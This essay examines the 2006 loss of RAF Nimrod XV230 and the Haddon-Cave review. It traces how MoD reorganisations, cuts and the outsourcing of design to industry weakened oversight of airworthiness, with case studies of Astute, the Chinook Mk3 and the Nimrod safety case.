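Haddon-Cave most regrets the loss of a few posts. One was Chief Engineer RAF, a three-star officer (an air marshal or equivalent) who in the 1990s was responsible for assuring the airworthiness of every RAF aircraft. He set the policy, had the regulations written and reported to the Air Force Board, the RAF's governing body. Sir Michael Alcock and Sir Colin Terry, the two officers who held the post from 1994 to 1999, were both distinguished aviation engineers who took a close interest in detail.

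The Chief Engineer chaired regular Support Authority Reviews of each aircraft type. The senior officers in charge of the type had to justify its airworthiness, and he cross-questioned them in front of other experienced engineers. Cowan criticised these meetings as "grand theatre" and pointed to the gulf in rank between the questioner and "the poor chap who is marched in". A former head of engineering policy recalled that anyone who did not know exactly what was happening to their fleet "would get skinned alive".

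Between reviews, a wing commander and four squadron leaders worked full time visiting the groups that looked after the aircraft (the forerunners of the project teams) and auditing how they managed airworthiness. They examined each group's processes and sampled its work and decisions. At British Energy, too, inspectors found the real problems by looking at results rather than procedures. The five auditors reported directly to the two-star officer who had delegated airworthiness authority to the groups, so he would hear from his own staff if someone was using it badly.

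The MoD abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF in 2000, when it merged the logistics commands into the DLO. The Support Authority Reviews ended, and full airworthiness audits became rarer. Some people in the organisation thought the audits were an imposition that added no value, and that stopping them would save money. Most of the remaining audits dealt with process, such as whether a project team was following its local procedures. Full airworthiness audits did not properly resume until late 2005.

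The Nimrod project team did well in the newer kind of audit. In February 2004 auditors judged its safety management system "comprehensive and robust (albeit probably expensive)". In September 2005 other auditors praised its accurate training records, well-managed hazard data and thorough process for delegating. Between the two audits, the team and its contractors finished the safety case that Haddon-Cave later found seriously deficient.

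Haddon-Cave thinks the old system would have been better suited to catching the problem. This is plausible because an experienced engineer asking unscripted questions can find an omission that a check of records cannot. But he gives no example of a Support Authority Review uncovering a dangerous fault, and five auditors could sample only a little of the work on the whole RAF fleet. The praise for the old system comes mainly from people who worked in it, and the strongest evidence for it is the poor performance of what came after.

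### Gaps in the chain of engineers

The RAF had also required any non-engineer in the engineering management chain to have qualified engineers in the posts directly above and below. A technical argument going up the chain could therefore never pass through two managers in a row who were unable to judge it.

Group Captain George Baber, who led the Nimrod project team from the early 2000s, was a qualified aeronautical engineer. From 2002 his immediate managers were, in turn, a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, and he did not report directly to an engineer until 2005. Haddon-Cave concludes that those three managers could not realistically have second-guessed how Baber was managing airworthiness.

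This did not necessarily break the old rule, which would have allowed one non-engineer above Baber as long as the next officer up was an engineer. But the rule depended on that engineer having time to supervise the work below the non-engineer. The next officer up had about 25 project teams beneath him, along with many other duties, and could not supervise them personally.

Baber led the team and was also its project engineer. The MoD allowed this if the team leader was a qualified engineer, and Baber chose to do both jobs. A team leader has to deliver on time and within budget, while a project engineer has to insist on good practice and safety even when that delays the work or raises its cost. As project engineer, Baber was the person best placed to challenge his own priorities as team leader. Haddon-Cave thought the arrangement unwise but did not blame Baber's superiors, because it was standard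 practice and Baber seemed very capable.

This followed from the way the MoD had organised its teams. McKinsey had recommended replacing departments based on specialism with teams based on projects, and the MoD created about 100 such teams. Haddon-Cave argues that a structure like this needs stronger independent checks than the one it replaces, because each leader's attention is naturally on the project. But to give the leaders more freedom, the MoD removed layers of management above them, some of which had provided audits and technical assurance.

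### The loss of defect analysis

The RAF once had a large in-house capability for analysing maintenance data. Its analysts could tell from thousands of individual defect reports whether a particular fault was becoming more common. When the Defence Logistics Organisation came under pressure to reduce its headcount, it made the deepest cuts in areas that did not deliver directly to the front line, including the one where the analysts worked. In 2004 it merged technical support for aircraft, ships and land equipment into one organisation, which left the aircraft teams without a dedicated service.

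The teams lacked the people to do the analysis themselves and the money to pay anyone else to do it. Haddon-Cave doubted that any outside firm had the necessary knowledge. Without such analysis, a reviewer has little evidence for testing a contractor's claim about fires. Nobody was monitoring the trend in leaks across the Nimrod fleet, and nobody had analysed the history of failures in the aircraft's ducts.

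It is less clear how far the cuts caused this failure. The 2004 merger came late in the preparation of the safety case, and Haddon-Cave does not say when the earlier losses among the analysts occurred. An organisation with good data and good analysts can also fail because it never asks them the right question.

Several other changes came in 2005, too late to have affected the original safety case, though they could have reduced the chance that someone would spot its faults afterwards:

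- In April the MoD took the two-star officer out of the chain that delegated airworthiness authority. Baber now held his authority directly from the four-star head of the DLO, who had far too wide a job to supervise him, and he told the review that he felt "abandoned".
- RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base in Scotland, lost its post of officer commanding engineering, under a trial of a different way of running the station.
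- At about the same time, the RAF largely wound down the Role Office at Strike Command's headquarters, whose engineers had analysed trends across the stations and audited them from outside.

The ministry restored the first two after the accident. In 2008, nobody at Kinloss seemed to know exactly what had happened to the Role Office.

The reorganisations also made it harder to know who was supposed to check what. In January 2005, 20 months before the Nimrod crashed, the ministry's own adviser on flying safety, the Defence Aviation Safety Centre, reported that people saw the airworthiness system as "a confusing and seemingly dysfunctional whole".

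### The warning of July 1998

Before most of these changes, one group of officers had told the RAF that the Nimrod force was stretched. In 1997 two of the RAF's most senior officers asked the Inspectorate of Flight Safety to review the airworthiness of the fleet, which was then nearly 30 years old. The inspectorate was independent of the people who ran and maintained the aircraft. Its head was expected to keep flying as a captain on at least one front-line type, and he talked to people of all ranks on station visits.

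On 24 July 1998, the review team reported "low manning levels, declining experience", poor morale and a general sense of overstretch. The force was trying to keep up its historical level of flying with far fewer people and a smaller proportion of serviceable aircraft. Most of the team's other concerns also stemmed from resources shrinking while demands did not. The team wrote that keeping the aircraft airworthy would require "highly attentive management" that was alert to early threats to safe standards.

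At a September meeting to discuss the report, these concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". A briefing paper the following month expressed regret that some of the content reflected "crewroom gossip/whinges rather than factual data".

The complaint about evidence may have been partly fair, since the passages Haddon-Cave quotes give no numbers. But the report's critics could have asked for them. Counting vacancies, years of experience and serviceable aircraft at a single base would have taken little work and shown whether the team was right. Haddon-Cave called the warnings "very prescient" and heard many of the same concerns from junior ranks at Kinloss ten years after the report.

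The warning was mostly about the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and only indirectly about the ministry's ability to judge a contractor's argument. The team predicted that a force with fewer and less experienced people would need closer attention from its managers, but it did not predict a fire or a bad safety case. Over the next seven years, the ministry gave those managers a lot of other work.

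In 2002 the ministry folded the Inspectorate of Flight Safety into the new Defence Aviation Safety Centre, which served all three services. The centre's director was not an inspector and could not audit below the level of the commands' headquarters. The RAF also ran down its other flight safety staff, apparently because it believed the centre would do the inspectorate's work. The inspectorate had warned about the Nimrods, but after these changes it could no longer check whether anyone had acted on the warning.

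The team's warning described a shortage that already existed when the government published the Strategic Defence Review that same month, which suggests that the trouble did not begin with the review. The ministry had lost nearly 13,000 civil servants in the previous three years, on top of the defence cuts that followed the end of the Cold War, and it had been short of engineers in 1988. Haddon-Cave calls the 1990s something of a "golden period" for airworthiness. That may fairly describe the Chief Engineer's reviews and audits, which were at their strongest then, but the supply of experienced people to support them was already declining.

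### General Cowan's defence

Haddon-Cave held Cowan and Pledger significantly responsible for what happened to the DLO. Cowan replied that critics had misunderstood the 20% target. He readily agreed that the figure was his own and could have been 15% or 25%, but he called it "aspirational", a stretch target to make everyone in the new organisation think ambitiously. He said he had not cut anyone's budget by 20%, including the Nimrod team's. He said the savings were to come from specific improvements, such as merging the storage organisations, and that staff would assess the risks of each one first. He maintained that setting up the DLO had directly caused "no cuts, either in manpower or in budgets".

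Reducing the cost of an output is a reasonable aim and is different from cutting a budget, because an organisation that merges three warehouses can spend less and deliver just as much. Cowan also inherited the funding shortfall and spent much of his time asking the ministry's finance staff for more money.

Haddon-Cave rejected the defence and called the emphasis on aspiration "somewhat naive, if not disingenuous". In a military hierarchy, he argued, a target from a four-star general is an order. Ambitious officers on two-year tours knew that delivering savings was the way to get promoted. A former project team leader told him: "It was a heinous crime to go above your resource totals." Haddon-Cave also thought it was no coincidence that the 20% figure matched the shortfall that had built up in the old air logistics budget, and called the figure "more a product of expedience than analysis".

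The ministry's own records support him on the main point. When it reported the DLO's first 5.6% of savings to Parliament, it listed the removal of "almost 1,000 posts" at headquarters among the measures responsible. This was while Cowan was in charge. In 2002 the ministry told McKinsey to find a way of delivering the full 20% on the original timetable, and the consultants' recommendations included the 20 to 40% reduction in manpower. Cowan had left by the time they reported, so he can't be blamed for accepting that recommendation, but it was a direct response to his target.

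He admitted that nobody had assessed the risks of the target as a whole, but said this was unnecessary because each change would get its own assessment. However, one assessor might approve ending an audit because a senior engineer still reviews each fleet, while another approves cutting the engineer's post because auditors still visit. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they leave nobody checking. Haddon-Cave concluded that someone should have considered the combined effect at the start.

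Licence Condition 36, which requires nuclear operators to control any reorganisation that could affect safety, took effect in April 2000, the same month the DLO began work. The MoD had no equivalent until 2006. Its version required whoever proposed a significant change to record the existing safety arrangements, analyse how the change would affect them, and review the result afterwards. Had this rule applied in 2000, someone would have had to list all the Chief Engineer RAF's duties and name who would take them over.

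The savings target may not explain every loss. The MoD abolished the Chief Engineer's post because it was merging three organisations into one, and it replaced the Inspectorate of Flight Safety because it wanted a body for all three services. Both changes might have happened even if the ministry had had plenty of money. Haddon-Cave found it difficult to identify the effect of any single change, though he had no doubt that together they had seriously weakened the system.

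Money does not fully explain why the ministry chose managers who weren't engineers, since a navigator costs about as much as an engineer of the same rank. Haddon-Cave found a growing view in the ministry that many posts no longer needed an engineering qualification. People who held this view thought modernised armed forces had more use for business and financial skills, and pointed out that companies were doing more of the work of supporting aircraft in service.

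## How did handing design to industry weaken the ministry's own knowledge?

Companies also took over much of the design work that the ministry had once done or directed itself. Job cuts removed people who could judge a contractor's work, and their successors did not get the design work that would have taught them to do so.

The change was especially large in nuclear submarines. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study of the Astute submarine programme written for the MoD by RAND, an American research organisation, describes the old arrangement. Up to the Vanguard class, which carries Britain's nuclear missiles, the ministry's own engineers and naval architects worked out each submarine's layout, defined its major systems and set the standards for building it. Hundreds of engineers and designers from the ministry and the Navy took part. The shipyard, usually the one at Barrow-in-Furness,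 then made the detailed drawings and built the boat. About 50 ministry staff at the yard oversaw construction and testing, and could approve small changes. The ministry specified and controlled the design as the design authority, and managed the suppliers as prime contractor.

In *The Ministry of Defence as a Customer*, a paper from around 1970, Rear-Admiral W. A. Haynes explained that the ministry could not establish the quality of a complex system by inspecting and testing it just before accepting it. The ministry needed experienced staff at the supplier's works who understood the technical problems and could continuously monitor the design offices, planning and production.

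The ministry's engineers also learned from this work. Crews reported problems with the submarines already at sea, and the engineers used those reports when specifying the next class, so they saw how earlier decisions had turned out. The old system still wasn't reliable, and Haynes mentioned major projects that the government had cancelled after costs and delays ran out of control.

### How the knowledge runs out

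When a prime contractor takes over the design, the ministry's engineers review design choices instead of making them. This may do little harm for some years, because the reviewers have designed things themselves. But new engineers don't get the same experience, and the ministry has less reason to keep training posts that lead to work it no longer does. Once the experienced engineers retire, the team that writes the next contract may not know which tests, calculations and data a reviewer will need ten years later. The contractor need not supply what the contract leaves out, so the reviewer will have less evidence as well as less experience.

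In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the American business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal described a similar process in companies. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know about the subject, and they gain much of that knowledge by doing their own research and development. A firm that gives up its own research saves money immediately but gradually loses the ability to understand other people's research, and it may not notice the loss because it would need the same knowledge to do so.

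Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on American manufacturers. They found that research spending varied with how hard it was to learn from outside sources, as expected if firms do research partly to learn. This supports the account of the ministry only indirectly, because they measured spending, not how well anyone judged a supplier's work.

In *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001), Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt studied a case closer to the ministry's. Aircraft engine makers were changing from hydromechanical to digital engine controls. They relied on outside suppliers for the controls but kept engineers who knew enough to specify, test and integrate them. In the paper's phrase, these firms "know more than they make". The researchers argued that a company can safely know little about a part if the part's technology changes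 at about the same pace as the rest of the product and designers can predict how it will affect the other parts. Otherwise, they argued, somebody has to understand how the parts work together.

By this reasoning, the MoD can buy boots without employing a bootmaker. What it needs to know about a submarine is less clear, because the prime contractor can integrate the parts. The engine makers kept their knowledge because they sold the finished engine and were responsible for it. The MoD is further from the design than they were, but it is responsible for the safety of the people on board, so it needs at least some of the same knowledge.

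A contractor may not keep the knowledge either. Shiffner and Mason argued that commercial pressure stops a company from keeping expertise it cannot fully use, and the Navy was becoming too small a customer to keep some specialists busy. When gears in the Trafalgar class submarines turned out to be misaligned, industry relied heavily on the ministry's specialists for a solution.

### The loss of the training grounds

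Many of the engineers who judged designs at naval headquarters had learned their trade in the dockyards, which Shiffner and Mason called a "vital seedbed" for specialists. People who repair ships see which parts fail. By 1994 the dockyards employed far fewer people, and the ministry sponsored fewer apprenticeships. Shiffner and Mason reported that the shrinking of the dockyards was already affecting headquarters.

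The Royal Corps of Naval Constructors trained the ministry's warship designers through a long professional programme that included tours at dockyards and shipyards. RAND credits its members' competence with allowing the ministry to act as design authority. Shiffner and Mason complained that the ministry was forming a broad Defence Engineering Service at the expense of the corps's deeper knowledge. The corps stopped recruiting as ministers moved responsibility for submarine design to industry.

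A training route can close long before anyone notices a shortage. Suppose a corps has 350 engineers, recruits ten a year and keeps each for 35 years, and that an engineer needs 15 years' experience to lead the review of a complex design. These illustrative figures assume that nobody leaves early or joins in mid-career. The table shows what happens if recruiting stops and restarts 15 years later.

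| Years since recruiting stopped | Engineers in total | Engineers with at least 15 years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 200 |
| 15 (recruiting restarts) | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 200 | 150 |
| 30 | 200 | 50 |
| 35 | 200 | 50 |
| 50 | 350 | 200 |

For the first 15 years, the corps has as many senior engineers as before and a smaller wage bill, so the decision seems only to save money. By the time the number of senior engineers starts to fall, recruiting graduates can no longer prevent the shortage. Hiring experienced engineers would help, but only if other employers have been training them.

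### The Type 996 radar

The Type 996, a surveillance radar for warships, was an early example of the ministry handing design to industry. The ministry bought it on a Cardinal Point Specification, a short document that states the main performance the customer wants and leaves most of the design to the contractor. The ministry hoped this would also pass the risk to industry. Five years after the radar entered service, the Navy concluded that the radar could not meet its operational requirement. Shiffner and Mason expected the remedy to take at least another five years, and the cost to the ministry was still rising.

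They didn't explain what was wrong with the radar or what a more involved customer would have done. Detailed specifications can also produce bad radars. Still, whatever financial risk the contractor had accepted, the Navy had to use a radar that did not meet its needs for years.

A short performance specification is even less suitable for safety. Haynes thought trials could check relatively easily whether equipment performed as specified. A ship's crew can measure the distance at which a radar detects an aircraft, but no practical trial can confirm that a fire is as unlikely as a contractor claims. The contract therefore has to specify the analysis and tests needed to support such a claim before a design exists.

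### The Astute submarine

The ministry gave industry much more responsibility for designing Astute, a new class of nuclear-powered attack submarine. The Cold War had ended and ministers wanted a smaller government. The MoD believed that private companies would manage submarine design more cheaply, and that the Barrow yard had made excessive profits on the Vanguard class. It adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off", under which the prime contractor would be the design authority.

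The ministry also wanted competition, although the Barrow yard had built nearly all of Britain's nuclear submarines. To attract other bidders, it combined the design, the first three boats and several years of support in one contract. GEC-Marconi, an electronics company that had never designed a submarine, won with a bid that the ministry considered cheaper and more innovative than the yard's. The company bought the yard during the competition, but the two bidding teams had to stay apart until the ministry awarded the contract in March 1997. When the yard's staff saw the details, they realised their new owner had not fully understood how hard the job would be.

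The contract specified much more than performance. It had 15 high-level requirements, such as speed, and about 13,000 technical ones, a few of which specified particular fasteners. The ministry wrote so much detail partly because it needed a usable submarine from whichever bidder won, even one with little experience. Some of the requirements were confusing or contradicted each other, and the programme later reduced them to about 3,000. A customer can write a long specification without understanding the design.

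Several of the ministry's technical assumptions were badly wrong. It expected to reuse so much from existing submarines that only four of the 13 major systems would need a new design, but ten were new or extensively modified. It also expected computer-aided design to save a lot of labour, but the software added to the cost. The contract paid for progress by measures such as the volume of pipe and cabling installed, so the yard installed pipes and cables before the design was complete and later had to rip some of them out.

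The ministry was slow to discover the delays and overspending. It had cut its staff at the yard from about 50 to four (two naval officers and two civilians). The contractor had no proper system for tracking progress, so even its own managers did not know how far behind they were. In August 2002 it emerged that the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

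A larger staff could have reported the trouble earlier, but the contract limited what the ministry could have done about it. The contractor controlled the design, and RAND found that the ministry was reluctant to ask for changes because they could raise the price, which it was trying to hold down. Engineers in that position may see a fault but have no affordable way to get it corrected.

The ministry had assumed that its skilled people would follow the work into industry, but many had already retired or changed careers, so the ministry lost knowledge that the contractor did not gain. The contractor had few submarine designers of its own, and its design team was in Farnborough, in the south of England, hundreds of miles from the people at Barrow who had worked on the Vanguard class.

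After handing over design, the MoD remained ultimately responsible for nuclear safety and kept final approval of the submarines' safety cases. For the first three boats, it would be approving arguments about a design it no longer controlled. The contractor also took over testing from the ministry and the Navy, although the yard had not tested a nuclear submarine for about ten years. In September 2007, three months after the launch of the first boat, an oil pump failure damaged the bearings of two turbine generators. RAND attributes the delays and mishaps of this period to lost knowledge and the lack of a structured test programme.

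It is hard to say how much of this trouble came from the ministry's loss of expertise. Nearly 20 years had passed since the design of the Vanguard class, and employment at Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Even the old design staff would have been out of practice, and the suppliers were too. On price, the ministry had the relevant knowledge but overrode it. It signed at £2.4 billion, below its own cost estimate, because officials feared that a new government might cancel the programme after the coming election. The contingency for unexpected problems had fallen from £451 million to £133 million during the negotiations.

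The ministry reversed much of the policy in 2003. It renegotiated the contract, adding about £430 million while the contractor absorbed about £250 million. It also increased its staff at the yard, eventually to more than 30, and brought in about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. From the fourth boat onward, the ministry is again the design authority. The programme improved, but so many things changed at once that it is impossible to tell which helped most. By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion above the original price and the first boat was 57 months late.

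RAND concluded that the ministry should have remained the design authority throughout. By then the ministry had less of the knowledge it needed to plan its own recovery. It asked RAND what capabilities it needed to manage and support submarine programmes, according to RAND's *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (2005). *Volume 2* proposes ways for the ministry to resume a larger role.

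### The Chinook Mk3 helicopters

The purchase of eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters went wrong because evidence was missing. In July 1995 the ministry decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. According to the National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), the new displays then turned out not to fit in the existing cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force flew Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the ministry could not afford one within its Mk3 budget, so it combined some of the old analogue instruments with new digital systems.

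To show that the software the new cockpit relied on was sound, someone needed to analyse its code and documentation according to British defence standards, but the contract did not require this. The ministry had expected to argue in the safety case that the displays were acceptable because they were based on those in the Dutch aircraft. This argument works only if the two systems are alike in every way that matters for safety. No other aircraft had the hybrid cockpit, so the Dutch evidence could not show that it was safe.

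The manufacturer had delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001, and they met the contract. But the ministry could not demonstrate that their flight instruments met its standards, so it restricted them to flying above 500 feet and clear of cloud, where pilots could find their way by looking outside. As a result, they could be used only for limited trials.

The missing evidence was hard to obtain afterwards. One of the main avionics contractors eventually indicated that it would allow access to some of the software data. The analysis would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the checking techniques did not suit the older software. Asking for the evidence in 1995 would also have cost money, but the ministry would have learned of the difficulty before it bought the helicopters.

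In 2007 the ministry gave up trying to make the Mk3 usable as designed and decided to convert it to the older Mk2 standard. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008) put the total cost at about £422 million, compared with an original estimate of £259 million. An omission from the Mk3 contract had helped keep the aircraft out of service, so the RAF fitted some of its existing Chinooks with a bolt-on night-vision package. Edward Leigh, who chaired the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, warned in UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) that the package made those helicopters harder to fly and was a key risk to their airworthiness.

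The National Audit Office does not attribute the omission to a loss of engineers, and the ministry placed the order before most of the cuts described above. Shortage of money played a part. The contract delivered only 55 of the 100 features that the ministry had called essential, and for most of the others nobody could find a record of why the ministry had not pursued them. The ministry still had people who recognised that the safety evidence was inadequate, and it refused to put the aircraft into service despite a shortage of helicopters. But because it had not specified the right evidence at the start, it refused only after paying for eight of them.

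Certification is also a concern for the 14 new Chinooks that the ministry is buying. The government's infrastructure authority listed it as a risk, and a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Chinook Helicopters* (2025) linked the concern to the timely sharing of information. The UK Defence Journal's *Progress on Chinook Extended Range certification* reports that flight trials, managed with the US government, are due in 2027, before the Military Aviation Authority agrees certification.

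### What ministers expected from smart procurement

In July 1997 the new Labour government's Defence Secretary ordered a review of how the Ministry of Defence bought equipment. The review team had 43 people from the ministry, 22 from industry and nine from McKinsey. The resulting policy, smart procurement, promised equipment that was "faster, cheaper and better". The ministry set out the reasoning in an essay published with the 1998 Strategic Defence Review.

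The reviewers asked whether the ministry needed a specialist procurement organisation or could safely leave procurement to the private sector. They concluded that it could outsource more of its routine buying, but for complex projects it had to keep "core management" in-house while buying in "specific skills".

This ruled out handing over procurement entirely, but it did not settle who should judge the engineering. An engineer who can find a flaw in a contractor's software analysis might count as core management or as a specialist to hire when needed. The essay recognised that staff needed professional skills, and it set out a career path for people who bought equipment, including a postgraduate course in systems engineering. But someone who takes that course and then manages contracts gets much less engineering practice than the engineers who designed the earlier submarines.

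Some of the reforms addressed real weaknesses. Projects would spend up to 15% of their cost on early studies and technology tests before the main commitment. Team leaders would stay for four or five years, long enough to deal with the consequences of some of their own decisions. Early tests might well have shown that the Chinook's displays would not fit, but they would have exposed the missing software evidence only if someone had known to ask for it. Smart procurement also reduced the number of formal approvals to two for most projects.

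The essay gave an initial estimate of about £2 billion in potential savings on buying equipment, which was modest compared with equipment spending of about £9 billion a year. The overrun on Astute alone came to about two-thirds of the estimated savings, although the ministry signed that contract before the reforms. RAND found that the number of technical staff on the submarine programme fell under smart procurement, on the assumption that industry would take over their responsibilities, and concluded that the cuts "went too deep".

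A decade later the reforms had disappointed. *Emerging Professionalism in a Defence Acquisition Workforce*, by Moore and Burgess, reported that independent reviews had found the ministry's performance well short of expectations, and that its growing range of contractors made it harder to remain an intelligent customer. Government and its advisers called for more professionalism, which they defined as commercial skill. The official framework for procurement leaders listed nine skills, including "intelligent client" capability, but not engineering. Moore and Burgess saw a case for making a business degree the basic qualification. Commercial training might have helped the ministry get better payment terms for Astute, but it would not have taught staff to recognise that evidence from a Dutch cockpit could not support a safety case for a British one.

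## Who checked the Nimrod safety case, and what did they miss?

The ministry restricted its Chinook Mk3s because its own staff saw that safety evidence was missing. The safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the RAF had flown since 1969, had more obvious gaps. The people responsible for checking it approved it anyway, some without reading it.

### The fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand province in southern Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, describes the aircraft's last minutes. Within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling, the crew received two warnings almost simultaneously, including one of a fire in the bomb bay. The cabin lost pressure within a minute, and the pilots turned towards Kandahar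 airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The heat came from a cross-feed duct. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, explains that the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. Its surface could reach about 400 degrees, and it ran through the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment that was beside a fuel tank and also contained fuel couplings.

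Enemy forces near the crash site cut short the investigation there, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The RAF's Board of Inquiry worked from photographs and recording equipment, and concluded that fuel had escaped into the bay and ignited on the duct. British and American accident investigators confirmed its main findings. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the Nimrod Review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct was the ignition source, but was less certain where the fuel came from. He thought an overflow during air-to-air refuelling was the most likely source, and a leaking coupling the next most likely.

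Three design decisions had brought the fuel and the heat together. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended it in about 1979 to supply an extra air-conditioning unit, and made the air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Both companies later became part of BAE Systems, which the ministry asked to write much of the safety case.

### What the ministry asked for

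New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft from September 2002, but the Nimrod project team had already started one. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case. George Baber, the project team's leader, described them in a progress report of June 2003, which Haddon-Cave quotes in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. In the first phase, the company had entered the aircraft's hazards in a database. In the second, due to finish at the end of January 2004, it was to "mitigate" them, meaning find or propose ways to control each one. The project team did the third phase itself, deciding how to treat the remaining risks.

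Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely. His executive summary is more exact, which matters because ministry staff gave the fatal hazard its final rating.

Choosing BAE Systems to prepare the safety case was reasonable, since it held the design knowledge. But the company would be looking for faults in its predecessors' work, and most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Martin Anderson, a former specialist at the Health and Safety Executive, writes in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* that people looked for old design documents that would show the aircraft was safe, instead of looking for ways it might be unsafe.

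A competent customer would have asked at this stage how the company planned to find out what crews did with the aircraft and what went wrong with it in service. The ministry had plenty of people who knew, because they flew and repaired Nimrods at RAF Kinloss every day. None of them took part in drawing up the safety case, as Haddon-Cave told the nuclear engineers, and very few knew it existed.

This point was clear enough that someone other than a safety specialist could have raised it. An assistant chief inspector of railways told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that safety cases by outside consultants were "completely ineffective", because the process only worked if people did it in-house and involved everyone concerned. The inquiry reported in 2001, the year the Nimrod work began.

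### What BAE Systems delivered

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. Some hazards were both. For many of these unfinished hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving the cross-feed duct, was among them. BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified.

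Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately kept the scale of these gaps from its customer. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that the task was complete and the others could sign it off. He held three of its managers primarily responsible. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, one was the flight systems and avionics manager, whom Haddon-Cave described as prepared to see the customer misled about how complete the work was.

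Nobody at these meetings needed engineering knowledge to ask the obvious question of how many hazards were still open, or to ask which of those might destroy the aircraft. If the company had given an evasive answer, the project team could have checked it against the reports. But the team had not read the reports carefully or checked the work in any other way. In Haddon-Cave's account, the ministry's side signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

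Tim Kelly, a safety specialist at the University of York, had described a similar trap in written safety cases. A safety case's writer claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, but the picture there is much less clear-cut. Kelly's remedy would be for the reader to check the log. He also observed that a safety case needs one person skilled enough to develop it and another skilled enough to challenge it, and that the second is too often missing.

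BAE Systems' conduct makes it harder to argue that lost expertise caused the failure. An honest contractor would have told the team how much work was left, and even a team with no engineers could have understood that. But the ministry keeps enough expertise to be an "intelligent customer" partly because some contractors won't volunteer bad news.

### What QinetiQ checked

The project team also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. The ministry had formed this technology company in 2001 from most of its own research agency, so it employed many former government scientists and engineers.

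Perhaps nobody knew exactly what QinetiQ's job was. In his June 2003 report to the senior committee that oversaw the airworthiness of the ministry's aeroplanes, Baber wrote that the company "has been appointed as the Independent Safety Assessor". But Haddon-Cave concluded that the team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and that QinetiQ had never clarified its role.

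Whatever its role was called, QinetiQ should at least have checked that BAE Systems had rated the risks appropriately and had included evidence that they were under control. Haddon-Cave found that it did neither. It sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. The Independent reported that QinetiQ's task manager either signed off reports unread or approved others doing so.

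The project team could have discovered this by asking its adviser what it had read and what it had found wrong. A reviewer who has worked through a long safety case nearly always has some complaints, so if an adviser has none, either the safety case is exceptionally good or the adviser has not looked at it.

A check by a second organisation is supposed to catch what the first one misses, but that depends on each reading the safety case for itself. The team had the agreement of its adviser, QinetiQ, QinetiQ had the manufacturer's assurance, and both heard that assurance in the same meetings. QinetiQ's involvement made the approval look better supported without adding any evidence.

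### How the fatal hazard became "Tolerable"

The project team still had a chance to catch the error, because it had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself in the third phase. Baber led the team, Wing Commander Michael Eagles was in charge of the part that dealt with the aircraft, and Frank Walsh was the safety manager. Haddon-Cave criticised the team for letting a relatively junior person manage the task without adequate supervision. He wrote that Walsh lacked oversight and insight into the airworthiness issues "which he was left to handle".

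A risk's rating depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. A fire in that dry bay could destroy the aircraft, so the rating depended on the likelihood. Baber told the coroner's inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion there "improbable", and admitted that the grade should have been higher. This comes from a press report copied into *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. Haddon-Cave dates the team's rating of the outstanding hazards to after the handover meetings. Whichever date is right, the team recorded H73 as "Tolerable", on a basis that he called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

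A competent reviewer would have asked where "improbable" came from. Thirty years without such a fire could not establish it, because a fleet's clean record is weak evidence about a rare event. The reviewer would then have asked what would put out a fire. Nothing would have, and Haddon-Cave told the nuclear engineers that the safety case did not address this. Even a tolerable risk has to be as low as reasonably practicable, so someone should also have asked what it would cost to add fire suppression, insulate the duct or use it less.

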